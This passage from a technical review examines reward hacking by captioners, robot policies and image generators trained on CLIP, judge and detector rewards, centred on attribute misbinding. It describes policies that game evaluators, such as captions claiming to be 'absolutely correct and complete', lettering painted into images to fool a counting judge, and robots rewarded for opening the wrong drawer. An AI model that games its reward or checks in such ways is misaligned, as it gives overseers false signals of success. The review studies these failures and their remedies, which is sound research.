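An experiment could test this by having people sort pictures into correct, swapped, incomplete and repeated, instead of recording one score for colour. If the evaluator does not distinguish correct pictures from swapped ones, the ratio of correct to swapped should stay constant as the number of candidates grows, while incomplete pictures disappear. For prompts like the blue banana, that ratio should be low regardless of the number of candidates.

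Penalized reinforcement learning allows a more precise test. A team could train the same generator at several values of β and plot the logarithm of the ratio against 1/β. This logarithm should change by m/β, so the slope estimates the margin m during training, which the team could compare with the margin from a swap test made before training. A mismatch would mean that training had not reached the best policy, or that the policy had moved to pictures on which the evaluator behaves differently.

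Training without a penalty should make existing biases grow. On prompts with even starting odds, some runs should drift towards the correct picture and others towards the swap, depending on the random seed. A negative margin would instead push every run towards the swap.

If an exploit has a small starting probability p, best-of-n should return it about half the time when n ≈ 0.7/p, which is 69 candidates in the repeated-features example. A team that knows how many candidates it will use can therefore calculate how rare a fault its tests must detect. With best-of-256, a fault that appears in one picture out of 370 should appear in about half of the results.

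## Captioners and agents trained on similarity rewards

When the policy writes captions, the optimizer can change only the words, not the picture. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a captioner to raise CLIP's similarity score. The models are long out of date, but the researchers recorded in detail what else changed as the score rose.

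### A captioner rewarded by CLIP

The captioner first learned to imitate human captions of COCO photographs. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, with CLIPScore as the reward R. For each picture, the model wrote one caption by beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences at once, and a "greedy" one by always taking the most likely next word. Each update followed

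[R(beam caption) − R(greedy caption)] × ∇ log P(beam caption)

Training made the model more likely to write the beam caption if that caption outscored the greedy one, and less likely otherwise. The formula has no penalty for moving away from the original captioner.

| Training | CLIPScore | Retrieval | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 21.8 | 110.3 |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 20.9 | 124.9 |
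| CLIP reward | 0.860 | 42.5 | 11.2 |
| CLIP and CIDEr rewards | 0.772 | 24.4 | 124.6 |
| CLIP and grammar rewards | 0.793 | 35.8 | 71.0 |

Retrieval is the percentage of captions for which CLIP ranked the right picture first. It was only 29.5% for human captions. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's words and phrases match those in human captions of the same picture.

With the CLIP reward alone, retrieval nearly doubled and CIDEr fell by 90 per cent. The captions often ended in unconnected words. One for a photograph of an elephant ends "tree area enclosure motion stance ear stance", and one for a man cycling past a train ends with the same last four words. An ending that fits two such different pictures presumably raises CLIP's score for almost any picture. It would do little for retrieval, which compares different pictures for the same caption. The repaired captioner's figures in the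 last row fit this explanation, because it kept about two thirds of the retrieval gain but only a third of the CLIPScore gain.

The researchers suggest that the low CIDEr comes partly from correct details that the human captions leave out, such as a blue sign outside a restaurant. Such details may contribute, but a reward for grammar restored 60 points, so bad wording must explain much of the drop. The retrieval result is also less impressive because CLIP supplied both the reward and the test.

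Contrastive training had done little to make CLIP sensitive to sentence structure, so the researchers added a small network that estimates from CLIP's caption vector the probability g that the caption is grammatical. They trained it, together with CLIP's text encoder, on human captions and on damaged copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, replaced or shuffled. The new reward was 2 × CLIPScore + g.

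This repair does not target misbinding. The "swap" operation in the paper's code replaces words with random vocabulary words and never exchanges two words of the caption. Shuffling could exchange two colours by accident, but of the 2,520 different orders of the words in "a red cube and a blue sphere", only two are well-formed captions with the colours exchanged. Because g depends only on the caption, it cannot show which of two grammatical captions fits the picture.

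The paper's measure of relations between objects has a similar gap. Annotators wrote phrases such as "parked in front of", and the researchers counted how many of those words appeared in the generated caption. The captioner trained with the grammar reward scored 27.5 per cent, against 19.8 per cent for imitation alone. This bag-of-words check ignores which object is in front of which. The code also matches words inside other words, so a stray "motion" counts as a match for "on".

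Human judgements are more informative. Ten people compared captions for 50 pictures. On attributes, they preferred the repaired captioner to the imitation-only one by 57.2 to 36.8 per cent. On relations, they were almost evenly split, at 44.6 to 44.2 per cent, although the researchers report a strong preference on every criterion. The attribute result does not establish better binding, since people may have favoured captions that mentioned more colours.

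### Judge models as rewards for captions

Later work has also rewarded captioners when a model can answer questions about the picture from their captions, as *Re³Cap* (2026) recounts. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared a reward of this kind with rewards from two judge models, using each to train the same small captioner. With one judge, the captions shrank until the captioner produced only ":description", while with the other they grew into long passages unrelated to the picture. Xing and colleagues trace the first failure to the judge's training data, which contained many short captions.

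They then tested how well a language model could answer questions from the captions alone. The average score was 39.9 before this training, 38.4 after training with the first judge, 42.5 with the second and 48.3 with their question-answering reward. The test closely resembles the question-answering reward, which gives the captioner trained on that reward an advantage. Training with the second judge also raised the score, so results from two small judges are not enough to support their claim that judge rewards are "fundamentally unreliable".

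The question-answering reward can check whether a caption pairs attributes with the right objects, using questions such as "What color is the frisbee?" Xing and colleagues also discarded questions that a model answered correctly without the picture, which guards against guessing. But the reward ignores anything that no question covers. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) found that the captioner trained on this reward often ended its captions by claiming that they were detailed.

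Huang, Salekin and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this when they trained captioners on a judge's rating from 0 to 10. Their smaller models learned to write sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete" instead of describing the image. One of them beat its untrained version in only 7.8 per cent of comparisons. This is reward hacking, but it does not involve pairing attributes with objects.

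Their alternative compares the captioner's first attempt with captions from five other models and turns the mistakes in that attempt into pass-or-fail criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a new caption meets. With it, a 3-billion-parameter captioner won 68.6 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version. A criterion that requires "the red bicycle" can also check pairing, but the criteria stay fixed during training, so they may not cover a misbinding that first appears later. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) bases its reward on differences between claims, which are checked against the image. This could catch such errors if the checker matches attributes to objects correctly.

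### Agents rewarded for matching an instruction

A similarity reward compares an agent's behaviour with an instruction. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) studies false positive rewards, which an agent receives for behaviour that does not carry out the instruction. It opens with an agent that must "take the red pill". "Take the blue pill" leads to a very different outcome, but the two instructions share most of their words and may have similar vectors.

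Catching the error is a binding problem only when both pills are in view. Red and blue then appear in the footage whichever pill the agent takes, so the evaluator has to register which one it took. If only one pill is in view, the evaluator can catch the error by recognising that pill's colour. Huang, Liu and colleagues used the pills as an illustration and did not test them.

They did test how the score responds when a matching behaviour and instruction are altered so that they no longer match. They played the behaviour backwards or added "do not" to the instruction. They also joined two tasks together, then reversed the order of either the behaviour or the instruction, or cut part of it off. The altered pairs still received high scores. Cutting the instruction down to the first task is a doubtful test, though, because an agent that does both tasks has arguably still followed the instruction.

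The agents played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and a Minigrid task in which they had to touch objects in a given order. One similarity reward used only the latest frame and the other used several. For comparison, some agents received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations. The scores combine success rates over subtasks and are comparable only within a column:

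| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than no added reward in every game. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward while falling off cliffs. Each instruction gave reward until its total reached a cap of 2, after which the agent moved on to the next one. An agent that scored 0.5 at every step would move on after four steps without having carried out the instruction. The Crafter result is weaker evidence because the fixed list of instructions was itself a handicap. It did not cover zombie attacks, for example.

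### Why false positives can do more harm

Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that rewarding the wrong behaviour is worse than failing to reward the right one. They treat the added reward as an estimate h(s) of how much future reward the agent can still earn from state s. In a bound they borrow from earlier work, the loss from learning with a biased estimate is at most proportional to B₁ + B₂, where

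B₁ = discounted sum of V(s) − h(s) along the best policy's path

B₂ = discounted sum of h(s) − V′(s) along the agent's own path

V(s) is the most the agent could actually earn from s, and V′(s) is the most it could earn once the estimate is part of its reward. Underestimates raise B₁ and overestimates raise B₂. If the estimate is pessimistic everywhere, meaning that some action always leads to at least the estimated amount, then B₂ cannot be positive. A single overestimate can break that condition. Overestimation can also compound, because the agent moves towards states with high estimates and so encounters more of the errors.

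The argument gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it does not prove that every false positive causes more loss than every false negative. False negatives also matter, because B₁ grows with each missed reward.

One experiment compared missing rewards with false ones. The first version removed a percentage of the rewarded states, while the second kept them all and added small one-off rewards over the same percentage of the map. The added rewards did more harm, but the comparison is uneven because a tenth of a map contains many more places than a tenth of a short list of goals.

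A second experiment in Montezuma's Revenge is more convincing. Agents with only an exploration bonus reached the exit every time, although having no instruction reward is equivalent to having one that misses every completed step. Adding a perfect instruction reward kept success at 100 per cent and sped up learning. When the instruction reward also gave a little credit for getting near each target, success fell to 73.3 per cent. When it ignored the order of the steps, success fell to 16.7 per cent, because agents kept walking to the door without first fetching the key. The best policy had not changed, since completing every step would still have earned the maximum reward, but the agents got stuck before they found it.

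### Paying once, above a threshold

Their remedy pays for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity passes a threshold q. They set q so that about 90 per cent of known correct examples pass. The reward is

r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p, 0)

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of steps on which that instruction passed during the previous round of training. An instruction that passes on 30 per cent of steps therefore pays only 0.7.

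In Minigrid, this raised the score from 12.4 to 37.5 for the latest-frame reward and from 19.4 to 33.6 for the other. It helped slightly in Montezuma's Revenge and lowered the scores in Crafter, where agents have to repeat actions such as drinking. On its own, the new reward still did worse than the exploration bonus in all three games. Combining the two scored 0.267 and 0.279 in Montezuma's Revenge, clearly above the bonus alone, but beat the bonus by only about one or two points in Minigrid. *VLAW* (2026) describes a similar precaution with a newer judge, counting a robot's attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8.

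A threshold stops small, undeserved rewards from adding up, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking. If taking the blue pill scores as high as taking the red one, a threshold that accepts 90 per cent of correct attempts will also accept about 90 per cent of wrong ones. False positives remained even though fine-tuning had included altered pairs as negative examples.

Recent models used as reward judges still have trouble telling whether a task is complete. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly put it down. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that robots trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed by learning behaviour that raised the predicted progress without finishing the task.

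*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can also reverse the score for the same behaviour. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses this sensitivity by searching for wordings that stop the judge from giving rewards too early. The chosen wordings removed all false positives, but this result comes from the same few demonstrations that guided the search. An evaluator could reward unfinished tasks and score reworded instructions inconsistently while still matching every colour to the right object, so these results do not establish attribute binding failures.

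### Robots that act on the wrong object

Robot experiments come closer to testing binding, because a robot can do the right thing to the wrong object. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) shows a robot dropping a product into the wrong basket. Two recent general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, kept raising their estimates of the robot's progress, and Opus's estimate reached the maximum. This is one selected example, so it does not show how often the models make this error.

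Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what happens when a policy trains on such a reward. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, two models that score robot behaviour from images and an instruction. Other runs used the simulator's own record of task completion. The table gives percentages of attempts, calculated from the starting rates and the average changes:

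| Training reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Right per wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 1.2 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 1.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 2.0 |

"Wrong drawer" counts only attempts that also failed to open the middle drawer. With either learned reward, the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and 0.32 over all attempts, most of which achieved little. Training therefore replaced weak attempts with both outcomes and barely changed the ratio of right to wrong, as expected when an evaluator barely distinguishes the two pairings. From a different starting policy, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.4 to 1.5, even though the wrong drawer scored higher on average, so average scores only approximately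 predict how the ratio changes.

Two routine checks missed the problem. Task success rose, and Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But only about 17 per cent of the failures involved the wrong drawer. Robometer ranked successes above those just 54 per cent of the time, and above the other failures about 91 per cent of the time, which gives

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

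Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer, so its scores evidently depended on whether a drawer was opened but not on which one.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube placed beside a decoy. When the decoy was nearly the same red and in one particular position, training on Robometer's reward raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. With the two cubes swapped, the same training eliminated wrong stacks. Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was, and this irrelevant bias determined the outcome. This is weak evidence of misbinding because Robometer may have confused the two shades of red. With a blue decoy, its score depended more on which cube the robot had stacked.

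Before training, a team can check for this problem by running the initial policy a few hundred times and sorting the results. If attempts on the wrong object score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training should make them more common. This test correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance.

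They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. These images no longer showed that the wrong drawer had been opened, so opening it earned little reward. Training on this reward gave 31.3 per cent right and 16.0 per cent wrong, close to the results with the simulator's own record. The method needs a simulator during training, but the benefit carried over to a real robot arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent after training on the ordinary Robometer score.

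## Image generators trained on alignment rewards

An image generator cannot change its prompt, so training can raise its score only by changing the picture. The rewards usually come from preference models, object detectors and multimodal judges. Researchers have trained generators with all three, but few have counted swapped attributes separately from missing ones.

### How the training works

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each step as an action. At step t, the policy receives the prompt c and the noisy picture xₜ, and draws a slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁. The evaluator scores only the finished picture x₀. Each step draws from a normal distribution, so its probability has an exact formula, and training can follow

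r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where the sum runs over the steps. A high reward makes every step that led to the picture more likely, including steps that had nothing to do with the reward.

In many newer generators, the starting noise fully determines the picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise at each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged, which gives the policy alternatives to try. They then draw a group of pictures for the same prompt and train on each picture's advantage:

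advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the evaluator ignores which colour goes with which object, and a group of four contains a correct picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, one with the colours swapped and two incomplete ones. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the correct and swapped pictures equally. Once all four pictures are complete, whether correct or swapped, they all score 1, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

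But if one of the four complete pictures scores 1.01 because it is sharper, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a negligible score difference into a full-sized update. If the sharpest picture happens to have a blue cube, training strongly reinforces the swap.

### A number written into the picture

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a reward for matching the prompt. The multimodal model LLaVA described each picture, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. The prompts were about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, and the pictures came to match them much better. The generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike" at the start, and it improved only because what it had learned from other prompts carried over. An exploit could spread in the same way to prompts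 on which the generator had never produced it.

On prompts that specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA, the evaluator, took the lettering as the count, which is a known weakness of vision-language models.

This is clearly reward hacking, but it is doubtful evidence of a binding failure. An evaluator that registers "six" and "turtles" without checking what "six" refers to would make this mistake, but so would one that counts badly and treats any text it can read as accurate. Black and colleagues present the case as an example and do not measure how often it happened. They trained without a KL penalty and chose the last version of each model before its images began to deteriorate.

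### Four rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues made the broadest comparison of rewards. They trained four versions of Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. One version trained on a preference reward, HPS, which is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. Another trained on a detector reward, Grounding DINO, which detects the requested objects. A third trained on a judge reward, ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth trained on HPS and Grounding DINO together. They tracked eight automatic scores over about 3,000 training steps.

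Training on each reward raised the scores most similar to it. HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered compositional correctness and agreement with the prompt. Most scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the judge raised that evaluator's own score but lowered the preference, aesthetic and picture-quality scores. Combining the rewards gave steadier but more moderate gains.

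Training on HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. Training on the detector or judge alone produced less varied images, with simple scenes and centred objects.

The image generators produced malformed objects under all four rewards. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, limbs were duplicated, object outlines overlapped, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures to test whether the evaluators detected such faults. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts.

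| Evaluator | Sound picture scored higher | Tie | Malformed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The detector and the judge tied on 71 and 74 per cent of pairs, respectively, and each scored the correct picture higher in about three quarters of the rest. HPS never tied, but its accuracy was close to chance, and it scored the malformed picture higher in nearly half the pairs. A tie would leave an optimizer's choice to other influences, whereas HPS would push it towards the malformed picture in those pairs. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", the detector and the judge gave both pictures the maximum score, and HPS scored the malformed one slightly higher (0.2893 against 0.2878).

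Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as a remedy. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. They used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the question without changing the model's weights. A program repeatedly collected the model's mistakes, had a language model rewrite the question in response, and kept the versions that worked best. ArtifactReward's lead on the 202 pairs is unsurprising, since Hong and colleagues designed it for exactly this fault.

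They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four training rewards. The next table gives results for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o. Each arrow goes from the result without ArtifactReward to the result with it.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
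| HPS | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.65 |

Realism improved in every case, and consistency with the prompt improved slightly in most. The aesthetic score of the HPS-trained models fell, probably because their colours became less exaggerated.

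The table also complicates the account of reward hacking, because it makes it hard to say that training made the small model worse overall. In GPT-4o's judgment, all four rewards had already made that model's pictures more realistic and more consistent with the prompt than before training. Only the larger model trained with HPS became worse on both measures. These results do not contradict the fall in compositional correctness, because WISE mainly tests general knowledge, with prompts like "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival".

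ArtifactReward's score did not rise meaningfully after training on any of the four original rewards, so training evidently did not remove the malformed objects. This does not show that training made them more common. If a fault doesn't affect an evaluator's score, training on that score should leave the fault about as common as before, apart from side effects.

Hong and colleagues did not count swapped attributes. A blue cube that should be red is a wrong combination, like a bear's head on a human body, but the cube can be perfectly drawn. ArtifactReward does not take the prompt into account, so the wrong color cannot lower the cube's score by failing to match the prompt. It might even give a lower score to a blue banana that the prompt asked for, because the banana looks unrealistic, although one version of its question includes an instruction to disregard "intentional surreal elements".

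### Training on tests of composition

Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on binding, because they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval score, which is computed by checking each detected object's colour separately. For prompts about colour, the generator received part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colours were also right. Swapped colours therefore reduced the reward, as did an unwanted extra object if the detector found it. Three in every 17 training prompts were about attribute binding.

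| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| The same, with objects absent from training | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| T2I-CompBench++, colour | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| T2I-CompBench++, shape | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second row comes from a separate run in which the generator trained on 60 kinds of object and was tested on 20 others. The large gain suggests that it learned something general about giving objects the right colours. T2I-CompBench++ extends the benchmark in which a BLIP model answers questions about the picture, so both the evaluator and the prompts are different. Colour still improved on that benchmark, but much less. Training removed about a fifth of the shortfall from a perfect colour score, compared with about 70 per cent of the shortfall on GenEval's binding prompts. Texture, which the reward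 did not cover, got slightly worse.

Some of the GenEval gain probably comes from training the generator to make pictures that the detector recognises easily. Kamath and colleagues' pass rates for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large imply that GenEval rejected at least 9.6 per cent of the correct pictures. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025), which refines the training method, reports scores of 0.97 overall and 0.91 on attribute binding for the Medium model. A detector that still rejected 9.6 per cent of the correct pictures could hardly give an overall score of 0.97, so training has probably reduced those rejections.

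Training on an alignment reward can lower picture quality. Liu and colleagues reached an overall GenEval score of 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty, so the training reward could not distinguish the two generators. Without the penalty, DeQA, an automatic measure of picture quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With it, DeQA was 4.01. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping for language models, but here it preserved quality at the same reward, though training took longer.

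In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained the older Stable Diffusion 2 directly on T2I-CompBench. Their selected examples include a black ball and a hexagonal watermelon that the original model and Black and colleagues' method both got wrong. Gupta (2025) reports in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* that the benchmark's own metric was both the reward and the test for colour, shape and texture. The scores therefore do not show whether another evaluator would give similar results.

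Together, these experiments support the prediction that training improves pairing when the evaluator can detect it. They provide little evidence about what happens to swaps when the evaluator cannot detect pairing. A single score for attribute binding also combines swapped colours with missing ones and does not count colours that leak onto other parts of the scene.

### Extra objects that satisfy a checklist

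A generator can also satisfy a checklist by drawing more than the prompt specifies. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found signs of this in FLUX.2-dev, a current open generator. For each prompt, a judge answers about 18 questions about the picture, and the faithfulness reward is the share answered "yes". When trained on this reward and a preference reward, the generator sometimes added objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also drew a solid wooden horse on the table.

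This resembles the exploit in which a picture with repeated objects outscores a correct one. But the horse is a hand-picked example, and Ban and colleagues did not count how often such objects appeared or how many had the wrong attributes.

To discourage additions, they wrote about 26,000 questions on what a picture should leave out. Asking these questions for every prompt also removed harmless background detail, so they used them only for prompts that a language model had classified as strict. They tested each trained generator by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare its pictures with the original model's on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, for two preference rewards. One was a model trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena website, where people compare pictures without knowing which generator made them. The other was PickScore, an older public model.

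| Training rewards | With the Arena model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| The same, plus questions on additions | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| The same, plus hack detectors as extra reward | 52.6 | 41.9 |
| Hack detectors as a veto instead | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Average of the third and fifth models | 66.0 | 62.6 |

The faithfulness reward alone won only 36.6 per cent, so neither type of reward was enough without the other. The questions on additions clearly helped with the Arena model but hardly at all with PickScore. Differences of about a point mean little, because each result comes from one random seed and the best of five saved versions on the same prompts.

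### Detectors for known hacks

Ban and colleagues based the hack detectors on an audit of 205 pictures in which their best early model had failed. They found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt specified another style. A judge can spot garbled text in a single picture, but excessive realism is harder to judge in isolation, so for that fault the judge compares the new picture with one that the frozen original model generated for the same prompt. It evaluates each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second picture.

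Ban and colleagues tried two ways of using the verdicts. The simpler one adds a reward for passing the detectors. This gives the generator another target, and it can then earn reward by pleasing the detectors. The alternative is a veto. If z is the preference reward after rescaling, so that an average picture gets 0, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new preference reward is

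z − v × max(z, 0)

If a detector flags a picture, a z of 1.2 drops to 0, while a z of −0.5 is unchanged. A picture without the fault gets no bonus for passing.

The model with the veto won 63.5 per cent of comparisons with the Arena model, against 52.6 per cent for the model with the added reward. GPT-5.4, used as a second judge, ranked the two in the same order. But the model with the veto did no better overall than the one without any detectors. More of its wins came from faithful content and clean text, and fewer from composition and style. Averaging the weights of these two models combined some of their strengths. In live votes on Arena, the averaged model was rated 1202 and the original 1133, a 69-point gap that corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. The votes are good evidence that people preferred the averaged model's pictures, but they do not measure binding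 separately from other qualities.

Comparing the trained model with the original helps detect faults that training introduces, but it would be much less useful for faults the generator already had. If the prompt asks for a blue banana and both models draw a yellow one, the comparison finds no drift. A detector for misbinding would also need to compare the picture with the prompt.

### Rewards that keep training

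Another defence updates the evaluator along with the generator. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected reference pictures by running a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, on the training prompts. They took it as a sign of reward hacking when the trained generator's pictures began to outscore the references on PickScore, and then retrained part of PickScore to rate the references higher. For rewards that follow fixed rules, such as a check for correct lettering, they instead added a second reward for similarity to a reference.

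The new method and ordinary Flow-GRPO scored about the same, but twelve human evaluators preferred the new method's pictures. Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with Flow-GRPO and to 22.78 with the new method, and both methods raised lettering accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. The evaluators preferred the new method's pictures for quality 70.0 per cent of the time with PickScore as the reward, and for aesthetics 85.3 per cent of the time with the lettering reward.

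Mao and colleagues found a KL penalty much less effective, with PickScore reaching only 21.84. Liu and colleagues lost very little of the reward with theirs, probably because they tuned its strength and trained for longer.

In a further experiment, the reward came from DINO, a general vision model, with an added layer trained to tell reference pictures from generated ones. The GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69, even though this reward does not take the prompt as input. A higher GenEval score therefore does not prove that the reward checked any pairing of attributes with objects. Clearer objects alone might explain the gain.

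A reward that ignores the prompt also could not fix swapped colours in general. If the training prompts include both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", the swapped picture for one prompt is the correct picture for the other. PickScore does use the prompt, so retraining could in principle teach it which colour belongs to which object. But the references differ from the generated pictures in many ways, and PickScore can learn to tell them apart by whichever difference is easiest to learn.

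### Penalties only where evaluators disagree

A KL penalty on every picture discourages improvements as well as reward hacking, so *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it only to suspicious pictures. The method takes the share of the current batch that a picture outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average of its shares on two other evaluators, ImageReward and an aesthetic model. A picture that beats 90 per cent of the batch on the training reward but only 30 and 40 per cent on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.55. Penalising roughly the most suspicious tenth of pictures was enough to prevent reward hacking in the paper's experiments.

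For misbinding, this works only if the other evaluators detect the swap. It could also backfire on unusual prompts. A correct image of a blue banana may rank low for appearance, which makes it look suspicious, and the penalty then pushes the generator back towards drawing yellow ones.

He and colleagues also recognise that a KL penalty keeps a rare picture rare when it earns the same reward as a common one. They therefore replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy being trained. This does not help when the rewards are exactly tied, because each new reference has the same odds as the old one, and the blue banana stays at 1 to 9. If one picture scores higher by a margin of m, each round of full training and replacement multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(m/β). If the swapped picture scores 0.01 higher and β is 0.02, one round cuts the odds of the correct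 picture to 61 per cent of their starting value, and five rounds cut them to 8 per cent. Their method also gives extra weight to high-scoring pictures that differ from the rest of the group, which could favour a rare correct pairing if the measure of difference detects it.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally how quickly a small bias can compound when training keeps replacing its reference. The paper's image generators learn from a critic's written corrections instead of a score. If a generator draws three monkeys for "four brown monkeys", the critic writes a fuller prompt that restores the fourth monkey but may also add a mossy log and sunset light. The generator then learns to draw from the original prompt what it would have drawn from the fuller one. When the researchers told the critic to favour sunsets, the share of pictures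 with sunset light rose from 2.2 per cent to over 80 per cent in five rounds. In a variant that replaced the teacher with the latest generator after each round, the share approached 100 per cent within two rounds.

Li and colleagues remove the bias by writing the critic's fuller prompt twice, once with the correct detail and once with the observed error. Both versions contain the mossy log and the sunset, and only the number of monkeys differs. Training on the difference kept sunsets below 4 per cent. It also raised the geometric Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 by 11.4 points for Qwen-Image-2512, 11.1 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.9 for FLUX.2-klein. The same method could use a pair of prompts with two colours swapped, to train which colour goes with which object without changing anything else in the scene. It is unclear from the GenEval 2 scores how much of the gain came from better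 binding.

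## Training evaluators on hard negatives

A hard negative is a wrong example that differs from the right one in a single detail, such as a caption with its colours swapped. Training on hard negatives is the most common fix for a similarity scorer that fails to detect misbindings. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 with NegCLIP, a fine-tuned version of CLIP.

### A swapped caption for every picture

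In ordinary contrastive training, CLIP picks each picture's caption from a batch that rarely contains another caption with the same words. NegCLIP adds a swapped version of every caption to the batch, so B pictures come with 2B captions. The loss for picture i becomes

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ exp(nᵢⱼ)) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the score of picture i with caption j, as before, and nᵢⱼ is its score with the swapped version of caption j. The loss in the other direction, from captions to pictures, covers only the true captions, because no picture in the batch belongs to a swapped one.

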